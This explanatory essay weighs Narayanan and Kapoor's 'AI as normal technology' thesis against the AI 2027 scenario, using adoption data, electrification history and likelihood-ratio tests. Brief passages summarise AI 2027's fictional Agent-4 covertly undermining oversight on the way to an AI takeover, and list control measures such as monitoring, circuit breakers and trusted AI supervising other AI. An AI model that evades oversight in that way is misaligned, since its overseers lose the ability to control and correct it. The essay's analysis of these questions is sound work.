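# Is AI Behaving Like a Normal Technology? The Evidence from 2023 to 2026

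## What does it mean to call AI a normal technology?

Researchers disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will change society. Some expect it to follow the path of electricity, the car and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. Others expect faster change, either because AI spreads unusually fast or because AI systems will soon do the research that produces better AI systems. The dispute took its present shape in April 2025 with the publication of two widely read texts, neither of which was a reply to the other. On 3 April Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people at nearly everything within a few years. On 15 April Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

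Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology thesis is that AI's effects on society will unfold over decades, as with earlier general-purpose technologies, and can stay under human control. A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy and that prompts further inventions. The opposing break-with-precedent view is that AI will change the world much faster than any earlier technology did.

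### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor or dull. In a 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, an autonomous intelligence that sets the course of events by itself. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect with deep sympathy for the argument, singled out the word "normal" as the worrying part. In a September 2025 restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that "AI as Technology" would, in an ideal world, have been the better title.

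Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe present AI as a tool, and think that comparing it to a humanlike mind does not help explain its effects on society. They predict that transformative effects will take decades, which is their median outcome, but they attach no probabilities to it. Their prescription is that people should keep control of AI, which they think requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. They also want governments to aim for resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from unforeseen harms.

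Combining a prediction with a prescription makes the thesis harder to test. If AI's effects stay slow partly because governments and companies choose caution, as the prescription recommends, it becomes hard to tell how good the prediction was. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the restatement that human choices could bring about radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*.

### Four stages, each with a speed limit

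The prediction rests on an account of how a technical advance turns into an economic one. Narayanan and Kapoor adapted it from diffusion-of-innovations theory, which is social science about how new things spread. Someone invents a method that makes AI more capable, a company builds a product on it, individuals and firms start to use the product, and eventually organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the stages with examples from software and names the kind of evidence that tracks each one.

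| Stage | Example from software | Evidence that tracks it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots | Benchmarks, which are standard tests |
| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare work with and without the tool |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators |

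Narayanan and Kapoor argue that constraints outside the AI system, or speed limits, slow the pace at every stage. In research, the limit is herding. Scientists crowd around popular ideas and neglect the rest, as they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed over a billion citations and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

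AI products often face a gap between capability and reliability. Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average in a test, while reliability is whether it does the task the same way every time, handles small changes, detects its own failures and fails safely. Developers close this gap largely through real-world trials, which are slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, a summary published by Second Thoughts that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, repeats their favourite contrast, between AlphaZero and Waymo. The game-playing program AlphaZero needed about three hours of self-play to surpass every human at chess. Waymo's self-driving cars and their predecessors have taken some 20 years to develop, because engineers had to evaluate each stage in field trials, and safety limited how much larger each round of trials could be than the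 one before.

Early adoption depends on how quickly people learn a tool and come to trust it. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this are one reason Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption wherever errors do serious harm. Adaptation is even slower because it often requires many parties to act together. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

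The stages also feed back into each other. In his slides, Narayanan says that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing, which requires users. If so, slow adoption also slows invention. This is the boldest step in the account. Without it, capability could advance quickly in the laboratory even if offices and hospitals were slow to adopt AI, and the speed limits would barely affect AI's development.

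### The electrification of American factories

Electricity is the model case for the last stage, and economic historians have documented it closely. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the steam-powered factory, where one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and belts carried the motion to the machines. The whole system ran all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire plant.

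Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began to sell power. Most early adopters simply used them to turn the old shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The savings were often disappointing, and in 1900 motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, as Tim Harford reports in the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

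The large gains came from giving each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and later giving each machine its own motor. With power arriving by wire, a factory no longer needed heavy overhead shafts or walls strong enough to carry them. It could be a light, single-storey building with the machines placed in the order of the work, and managers could alter one department without shutting down the others. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share of factory power at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output relative to the capital and labour used had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. About 40 years passed between the first motors and the rebuilt factories,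 which is the figure Narayanan uses.

Factory owners had reason to wait because their steam-era plants still worked and scrapping them did not pay. The real price of power from utilities fell substantially only from about 1914 to 1917. David and Wright also reject a purely technological explanation of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. This changed how firms hired and organised workers just as they were building the new factories.

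The 40-year delay reflects the conditions of American industry at the time and should not be read as a forecast for AI. Part of the delay came from buildings and machinery that a firm buying software does not have to tear down. Electricity also could not help anyone redesign a factory, whereas a capable enough AI might adapt itself to the job. Newman expects this objection from people with shorter timelines. Still, steam had a long delay too. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) summarises, found that its gains came only after 1830, some six decades after James Watt patented his improved engine. Electrification also shows that "normal" need not mean smooth, because productivity growth in American factories was weak for a generation and then jumped within a few years.

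### The thesis restated

In their September 2025 restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor reduced their position to the claim that a long causal chain connects increases in AI capability to effects on society. Benefits and harms arise only when people deploy AI, meaning that they make a capability available to users in a product. The length of this chain gives individuals, companies and governments many points at which to steer the outcome. Many of the limits on AI's effects lie outside the AI system, so an AI does not remove them by improving its own design.

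Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. Diffusion is the spread of actual use through an economy, including how often, how long and for what purposes people use the technology. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people then need time to change how they work.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not predict that AI capabilities will stall, and they ask readers not to count a disappointing model in favour of their thesis or a breakthrough against it. This is consistent, but it makes the thesis harder to test. They admit that many readers find it almost tautological, and there is little to test in a causal chain until somebody says how long it takes to run. Their estimate of "decades" supplies most of the testable content. Their position on self-improvement is less settled. They intend the thesis to hold even if AI begins to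 improve itself, but they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong in that case, and in 2026 Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity comes.

The economic half of the thesis is that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety half is that people can keep control of AI without solving alignment, the problem of giving an AI system goals that match what people want. The control methods Newman lists include testing before release, monitoring in use, circuit breakers that halt a system when it leaves defined limits, limiting a system to the abilities its job requires, and using simpler, better-trusted AI to supervise other AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want these controls anyway, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying.

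One can accept either half without the other. Someone might expect hospitals to take thirty years to reorganise and still fear that a single badly controlled system inside an AI company could do great damage much sooner. Another person might expect AI to spread very fast but remain firmly under human control. Both halves rest on the premise that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at nearly everything, is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Evidence against that premise would weaken both.

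### The case for a break with precedent

Kokotajlo and colleagues reject the idea that AI is a normal technology. They predict that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution, and their scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI to do AI research. The turning point is the "superhuman coder", which co-author Eli Lifland described on the Lawfare podcast as a system as good as the best human coder but much faster and cheaper. Large numbers of such systems can build and monitor experiments, stop failing ones early and give the computing power to better ones. This produces better AI, which takes over more of the research, in a repeating loop called recursive self-improvement.

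According to a forum summary of *AI 2027*, the scenario has the superhuman coder, the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence arriving within months of each other in 2027, though *AI 2027* stresses how uncertain this is. The company's staff lose control of events, and an AI called Agent-4 covertly undermines oversight while preparing its successor, Agent-5. The story has two endings, one in which AI takes over and one in which people slow down in time to keep control.

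The scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, depends very little on the wider economy. The adopters that matter most in it are the AI laboratories themselves, the government and the military. The paper argues that laboratories face little regulation and are good at using AI, so the barriers that slow adoption in hospitals barely affect them. Once they had superintelligence, they could use it to tackle the remaining bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

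The group responds to the speed limits by pointing to data efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so the two decades that self-driving cars have needed reveal a weakness of existing AI that future AI may not share. This reply works well for driving but less well for medicine. A system that learned more from each observation would need fewer miles on the road, but a clinical trial would still have to wait until patients get better or worse, and Narayanan notes that trials often take 10 to 15 years.

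Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not need a sudden jump either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins, and the AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment. Exponential growth is also continuous, though very fast, so both sides can call the change "gradual" while expecting very different rates.

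Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a sharper marker. It means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, including learning new tasks, as well or better, faster and more cheaply. In November 2025 the two teams published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which the *AI 2027* team predicts a radical transformation within a decade, up to and including superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor treat strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so in their view nobody will reach it by enlarging language models in a laboratory. They accept in the joint statement that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within ten years, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

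### Spreading fast now, or improving itself later

People who expect AI to break with precedent make two claims. The first is that AI is already spreading abnormally fast. The AI Futures Project writes that AI appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever, because it is so general, and in some ways so similar to humans, that workers can use it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. Workers often use AI this way against company policy. On this view, the boldest users set the pace of adoption, so the caution of hospitals and courts matters less than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. The second claim is that AI will become abnormal later, through recursive self-improvement. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected this to begin within 2 to 10 years.

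Adoption data are direct evidence about the claim that concerns spread, provided that they measure diffusion and not just deployment. They provide little evidence about self-improvement, because a laboratory could automate its research while most firms still ignored AI, and AI could spread at record speed without ever improving itself.

The AI Futures Project calls self-improvement its key point of disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay discussed it only briefly. Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that they do not think self-improvement leads to superintelligence, because no improvement in technical design can remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI. Even a clear laboratory demonstration of self-improvement would therefore not settle whether, or how quickly, the improved system could get past regulations, trials and working habits outside the laboratory.

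## Which predictions separate the two views?

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop for people on both sides of the dispute. The participants included Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. They looked for near-term predictions on which the two camps strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Carlini later drafted the two teams' joint statement, which the magazine Asterisk published that November.

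The teams agree that AI is broadly a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be. Until strong AGI arrives, they expect workers who lose a task to AI to move to another. Similarly, they expect that automating one step of AI research will leave another as the bottleneck, so research will speed up but not dramatically. They expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, once they trust the AI and have built workflows around it. The *AI 2027* team adds in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if it matches top people at many jobs long before it matches them at nearly all.

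Both teams think it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system will outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, leading models of 2025. Yet neither team would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but would not accidentally send the customer to London or report a booking that never went through. Both teams also expect early 2029 to look basically like 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. In mathematics, that last expectation proved wrong within a year, as a later section describes.

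When AI saturates a benchmark, matching or beating human experts on all of it, the result will do little to settle the disagreement, because both sides have already explained how they would interpret it. Narayanan and Kapoor think most benchmarks have poor construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between test scores and practical value but considers it smaller, and it treats a few benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated.

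Slow diffusion does little to separate the two views, for the same reason. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but says it does not follow that AI is normal. The joint statement supports the critique, since the *AI 2027* team also expects a gradual start. The teams disagree about when strong AGI will arrive and by what route. In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Eli Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect any route to strong AGI to depend on slow feedback from the real world.

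### How much should an observation count?

A likelihood ratio measures how well an observation separates two views. It is the probability of the observation under one view divided by its probability under the other. Someone who learns of the observation should multiply their odds by the ratio:

new odds = old odds × (probability if AI breaks with precedent ÷ probability if AI is normal)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a reader thinks the normal technology thesis is three times as likely as the break-with-precedent view. The odds of a break are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The reader then learns that most hospitals still keep AI out of treatment decisions, which had a probability of 90% under both views. The ratio of those probabilities is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so the reader stays at 25%.

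Next, a small team builds an agent that runs everyday errands online without mistakes. This had a probability of 50% under the break-with-precedent view and 10% under the normal technology thesis. The ratio is 5, so the odds become 5 to 3 and the probability of a break rises from 25% to about 63%. If nobody had built the agent, the ratio would have been 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, and the probability would have fallen to about 16%, a much smaller change.

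Many confident predictions have a ratio close to 1. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project listed figures for AI use by doctors, lawyers and programmers and said they were the lowest they would ever be. That is probably right, but Narayanan and Kapoor also expect use to grow, so only the speed and depth of the growth can distinguish the two views.

An event that both sides thought unlikely can still be informative. If one team gave it a probability of 10% and the other 2%, its occurrence favors the first team by a factor of 5. A possible example is in the joint statement, where the two teams wrote that AI would not be capable of operating autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. Six months later, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, saw "mounting evidence" that agents could work with little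 or no help for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks. Both teams seem to have been too cautious. The team that thought this less likely should lose more credibility, but neither gave a probability, so we can't tell which team that is.

Multiplying the ratios of two observations is correct only if the observations are independent under each view. If they are, two ratios of 5 combine to 25 and move the reader from 25% to 89%. But observations often share a cause. A better coding model can raise several benchmark scores, lengthen the tasks that engineers hand over and increase the share of code that AI writes at an AI company, all in the same month. Treating these as separate pieces of evidence would count one improvement three times.

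The right procedure is to ask how probable the second observation was under each view, given the first. Suppose it was 90% likely under the break-with-precedent view and 60% likely under the normal technology thesis. The second observation then has a ratio of only 1.5, the combined ratio is 7.5, and the reader ends at about 71%. If the first observation made the second certain under both views, the second would add nothing and the reader would stay at 63%.

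The arithmetic requires probabilities that the two sides have mostly not provided. Narayanan and Kapoor decline on principle to put numbers on their outlook. The *AI 2027* team gave median dates for strong AGI, but these don't show how likely the team thought any particular observation was. The best substitute is a list of observations that one side has said in advance would count against its view.

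### Six tests

Narayanan and Kapoor made some predictions in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan named further tests in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 debate with Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy. They discussed what evidence would change his mind. Later sections report how each test has turned out.

| Test | Result that would count against the normal technology thesis | What is at stake |
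|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and persuasion (essay) | AI clearly beats trained people at predicting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests | Whether AI can far exceed human ability |
| High-stakes work (essay) | Organisations quickly adopt AI for tasks where errors do serious harm | The speed of diffusion |
| Transfer (debate) | AI that trained on games and simulations does messy real-world tasks well | The speed limit on AI development |
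| Dependable agent (debate) | Somebody builds an agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, at any price | The gap between capability and reliability |
| Cybersecurity (debate) | Advances in AI help attackers more than defenders | Whether society can contain misuse |
| Deference (debate) | AI companies let AI lead teams and spend large sums | How suddenly AI could affect the outside world |

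The prediction about forecasting and persuasion comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human ability. They think there are few real-world mental tasks in which AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess. Much of the error in forecasting is irreducible because outcomes depend partly on chance, and they think trained people, particularly in teams with simple software, are already close to the limit of accuracy. Their prediction about persuasion covers only persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that in one well-known study of dangerous capabilities, participants gave up nothing in some of the persuasion tests and little in others, such as a £20 bonus that they gave to charity, as people often do without any AI urging them to.

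Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the prediction needs to be more precise. They do not know how much to allow for familiar human weaknesses, such as limited patience or poor calibration (being more or less confident than one's record justifies). An AI might win only because it never tires of arguing, and the two sides could then disagree about whether the win counts.

Human forecasting also keeps improving. The AI Futures Project argues that someone writing in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the upper limit of forecasting, and someone in 2010 would have chosen individual "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this supports their view, because they think people owe their abilities to training and tools, including AI. But then the test needs a rule about which tools people can use. A team that could consult the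 strongest AI would rarely do much worse than that AI, even if its members contributed nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "simple automated tools" seems to exclude such help, though they do not say which tools count as simple.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction of slow diffusion in high-stakes work on a survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individual people will do, in fields such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. They found that most of these systems used decades-old statistical methods, and found no sign of transformers, the design behind today's language models. The AI Futures Project dismisses these systems as products of the 2010s, when an institution had to buy and install a specialised tool, whereas doctors and lawyers now simply open a chatbot.

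The result of testing this prediction depends heavily on whether one counts professions or tasks. As Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a doctor who uses AI to transcribe dictated notes works in a high-risk profession but is not taking a high risk. A survey showing that most doctors use AI would therefore not contradict the prediction, but it would be contradicted by evidence that hospitals had begun to let AI choose treatments.

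### What would change Narayanan's mind

The speed-limit argument depends heavily on how well skills learned in simulated settings transfer to real work. Narayanan thinks that AI can learn to handle rare and awkward cases, but that it must do much of this learning in real organisations doing real work. Cotra asked what would follow if developers could do most of the training on games, code and other simulations. For example, ten million practice runs on video games might reduce the number of real examples an AI needs to become a lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. Narayanan agreed that such strong transfer, or convincing simulations, would count heavily against his view. The most persuasive experiment would be to develop a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client, entirely or mostly in a laboratory.

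Outsiders can rarely run this test cleanly because they do not know what a company trained its model on. What looks like transfer may be something the model has practised. Narayanan suggested giving a model a phrasebook for a language absent from its training data and seeing how well it learned. Cotra knew of such a study but found it unsatisfying because it aimed for less than fluency, and Narayanan agreed that human-level fluency was the right standard.

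He also described a toy test in which he plays rock-paper-scissors with each new model and lets it go first, so he always wins. When he asked why he was so good, a typical answer was that he must be skilled at reading robot minds. The model had not recognized that players take turns in a chat. Narayanan doubted that better reasoning could make up for such a poor grasp of context, but said that experimental evidence would shift his view.

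Cotra asked Narayanan about an agent that a small engineering team had made reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, but that was too slow and expensive to sell because it triple-checked everything. Narayanan answered, "That would be super convincing," since he did not expect costs to remain a barrier for long. At the time, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could make agents reliable. A general-purpose assistant good enough that he wanted to use it by 2025 or 2026 would have been "a big shift". It would have meant that developers had overcome half a dozen barriers, including cost and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an agent), within a year or two.

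Cotra also offered a rival explanation of why agents fail. She thinks AI still lacks one or two particular abilities, such as noticing its own mistakes and learning from few examples. Once these reach human level, reliability might improve quickly across many tasks, with no need to fix errors one application at a time. Narayanan conceded that the gap could in principle close quickly, but he thinks it will most likely take a long time. If Cotra is right, agents should become dependable at many unrelated tasks at about the same time, whereas if Narayanan is right, they should improve slowly, one kind of work after another.

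This test overlaps with the one about transfer. An assistant that trained mostly in simulation and then worked reliably on ordinary websites would pass both, so multiplying the two ratios would overstate the evidence. Success on this test would also be stronger evidence than failure. Both teams said in Asterisk that unreliable agents in 2029 would not surprise them much, so continued failure until then is weak evidence for either view.

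Cybersecurity tests a different part of the thesis. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, explains that their argument about jobs rests on slow diffusion, while their argument about misuse rests on the balance between offence and defence. Attackers do not have to wait for companies to reorganise, so AI could tip that balance towards them even if the economy changes as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Narayanan told Cotra that such a shift would convince him that defenders cannot keep up beyond some level of capability, and that society should then consider where to slow down. In April 2025 he saw no evidence of it in any domain.

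A count of attacks, or a model's score on a hacking test, does not measure the balance between attackers and defenders. Defenders can also use AI to scan their systems, and an intruder who finds one weakness may still face further layers of protection. Narayanan would like to see more contests like the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran for two years until 2016. It set AI against AI, and automated defenders had to protect a complex system continuously and respond within seconds. As far as he knew, nobody had repeated it, so people have to infer the balance from incidents and tests of attacking skill.

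The last test concerns what AI companies do in private. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine that outsiders could see these companies' internal experiments, logs and surveys, and saw the companies rapidly handing authority to AI across many kinds of work, until AI systems were leading teams, deciding on purchases and moving significant amounts of money. He replied that this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed. This test comes closest of the six to the dispute over self-improvement, because Cotra's main worry is that companies will use AI almost exclusively for AI research while the outside world sees little change. It is also among the hardest to run. Cotra doubted that outsiders would get such access, and both of them support rules that would make companies disclose more.

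Deference to AI counts against Narayanan's view only if it comes early. He told Cotra that the world is "definitely headed" for a time when chief executives have to let AI make their decisions to compete. He compared this to how companies today need the internet, and he expects the change to take decades. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that an AI able to make most of the big decisions in a company would be AGI or something very close to it. The objection has force, because if "normal" can describe such a world, the two views differ only in how soon they expect it. AI companies deferring to AI by 2027 would be evidence against Narayanan, while a whole economy doing so by 2060 would fit his expectations.

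### Can the thesis be refuted?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis looks almost tautological and tell readers not to count breakthroughs against it, which has given critics grounds to suspect that no evidence could refute it. The AI Futures Project tried and failed to get them to commit to a timeline. It guessed 50 to 100 years from their comparison with the gap between industrialisation and electrification, but it could not tell whether they would accept 25 or 200. When the *AI 2027* team asks what 2027 will look like, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it will look much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview.

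In his debate with Cotra, Narayanan argued for comparing whole worldviews instead of relying on narrow forecasting questions. Each side would propose a set of indicators and predictions, researchers would gather the data, and people would judge which worldview fitted it better. Forecasters want questions with clear yes-or-no answers, which pushes them towards narrow ones. For example, the forecasting website Metaculus has a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters put the chance of parity by 2040 at 95%, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this is little guide to AI's effects on society. Narayanan said the claim that the outside world limits the speed of AI development is too loose for Metaculus but can still be tested.

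This method is reasonable, but it leaves a great deal to judgement. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that as more evidence about diffusion comes out, each side seems to grow more certain of its own interpretation. Fisher and Severini (2025) offer an explanation in *Making AI Inevitable*, arguing that people who disagree about AI's future disagree less about the technology than about history, specifically how far ahead anyone can predict and whether technical progress keeps accelerating. Two readers who differ on these points will give the same observation different likelihoods. More indicators do not help unless both sides write down how probable they think each result is before the results come in.

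The rule about breakthroughs is sound for an ordinary new model, because both views predict one about equally well (a likelihood ratio near 1). But it can't cover every breakthrough, because Narayanan had already told Cotra that a single dependable agent would be highly convincing. He and Kapoor also write in the guide that their claims will be much harder to defend once agents cross the capability thresholds for transforming particular fields. If they are wrong, they expect to be completely wrong rather than slightly.

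The charge therefore holds against the bare claim of a causal chain, which no outcome could refute, because even a very sudden effect has to pass through some kind of deployment. But the estimate of decades and the six predictions in the table can be proved wrong. The danger is that defenders will respond to a failed prediction by retreating to the causal claim. Narayanan and Kapoor make this easy by writing that anyone who shares their causal understanding already subscribes to the thesis.

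Those who expect AI to break with precedent can avoid being proved wrong by moving the date. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's was 2031. By November, these forecasts were two to four years later. Changing an estimate in response to evidence is good practice, and the team published the change. But a prediction that is postponed after every uneventful year can never be wrong. Fisher and Severini cite the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal production and in 1909 expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They distinguish people who consider a technological transformation inevitable from those who consider it likely, and only the second group can be shown to be wrong.

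In the joint statement, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen consider it more likely than not that AI companies will automate AI research and achieve superintelligence within a decade. Suppose, again for illustration, that they give this outcome a 60% chance and that the normal technology thesis implies 5%. If it happens by late 2035, the likelihood ratio is 12 in favour of a break with precedent. If it does not, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42, which would cut the odds on a break by more than half but not bring them close to zero.

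## Has AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, counting everyone who uses it at all. Its spread looks much slower when measured by the working hours in which people use it, and firm surveys and payment records give different results again. Whether AI is already spreading abnormally fast depends on which of these measures best reflects diffusion.

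### People who use AI at all

OpenAI reports the largest user counts. ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gave a total of 1.2 billion. These counts include someone who asks for one recipe a week and a programmer who uses the tool all day equally. They also cannot show what share of a country's people use AI.

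*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reported the first representative US survey on the use of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI*, describes how the three economists surveyed over 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024, using methods that mirror the government's labour force survey. They found that 39.4% had used generative AI, and that 28% of those with jobs had used it for work.

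ChatGPT was less than two years old at the time. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that the internet had reached 20% of adults after two years and the personal computer had reached 20% after three, the earliest point the researchers could measure. By this measure, AI spread about twice as fast as either.

The same team has repeated the survey regularly. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that use had risen by 10 percentage points in a year, to 54.6%. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the results, puts use at 60.8% in August 2026. Growth has slowed from about 10 points in one year to about 6 in the next, which is normal for a technology that most people have already tried.

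The early figures are less certain than they look. A 10-point rise to 54.6% implies that about 45% of adults used AI in 2024, not the 39% the team first published. Bick, Blandin and Deming also revised their comparison with the PC. In a June 2025 draft, they wrote that workers had adopted AI as fast as the PC, but in the version *Management Science* published in 2026 as *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they concluded that workers had adopted AI faster. The tracker now shows that AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the PC took.

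Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in the AI Futures Project's reply to them, object that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend with each technology and the high cost of buying a PC. Anyone with a phone or laptop could use ChatGPT for free, so AI spread through devices that had taken decades to become common. This explains much of AI's lead, but the lead is still real, because low cost is a property of AI and one reason to expect that it could spread faster than machinery did. However, low cost does little to speed up the reorganisation of work, which took the most time when factories electrified.

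### Hours of work

Bick and his co-authors estimated in 2024 that workers were using AI in 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this estimate when they argue that adoption is shallow. A simple calculation turns it into an effect on labour productivity, which is output per hour worked:

gain in productivity ≈ share of hours with AI × share of time that AI saves in those hours

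With a time saving of 25%, the low estimate gives 0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125% and the high one gives 3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%. CFO Dive reported that the researchers called this range "highly speculative".

Later waves have produced higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of hours rose from 4.1% in 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the same 6.3% for the May wave, in which 45.2% of workers used AI for their jobs. In the newest wave, from August 2026, the share was 5.3%. The table repeats the calculation for each estimate and adds the time workers say they save.

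| Estimate | Hours with AI | Productivity gain at a 25% time saving | Hours saved, as workers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, first estimate | 0.5–3.5% | 0.125–0.875 points | |
| 2024, later series | 4.1% | 1.0 points | 1.6% |
| May 2026 | 6.3% | 1.6 points | 2.2% |
| August 2026 | 5.3% | 1.3 points | 2.1% |

By the newest figure, AI makes American labour about 1.3% more productive than it would be without AI, which is above the whole range that Narayanan and Kapoor quoted. Most of the difference comes from better measurement rather than growth, because the share of hours in the later series was already 4.1% in 2024. The figures of 0.5% for 2024 and 5.3% for 2026 come from different methods, so they don't show that use grew tenfold. Within the later series, the share of hours grew by less than a third in about two years.

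The tracker gives two figures for use at work in August, 40.5% and about 44%, both below May's 45.2%. Each wave covers only about 5,000 people, so the fall may be noise. It would take several more weak quarters to show that use at work has stopped growing.

In August, workers reported that AI saved 2.1% of all hours, or about 40% of the hours in which they used it, which is more than the 25% the calculation assumes. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, but the survey may also miss the largest savings. Users report how many additional hours they would have needed last week without AI by choosing a bracket, from less than one hour to more than four, according to the notes to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. Someone who saved five hours would choose the same bracket as someone who saved thirty.

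The hours share is a good measure for a chatbot that helps while its user works, but it will increasingly understate the spread of AI as people hand longer tasks to agents that work alone. A programmer might spend ten minutes describing a job that an agent then works on all night, and the measure would count only the ten minutes. The 25% is also a single average for every use, from polishing an email to writing software.

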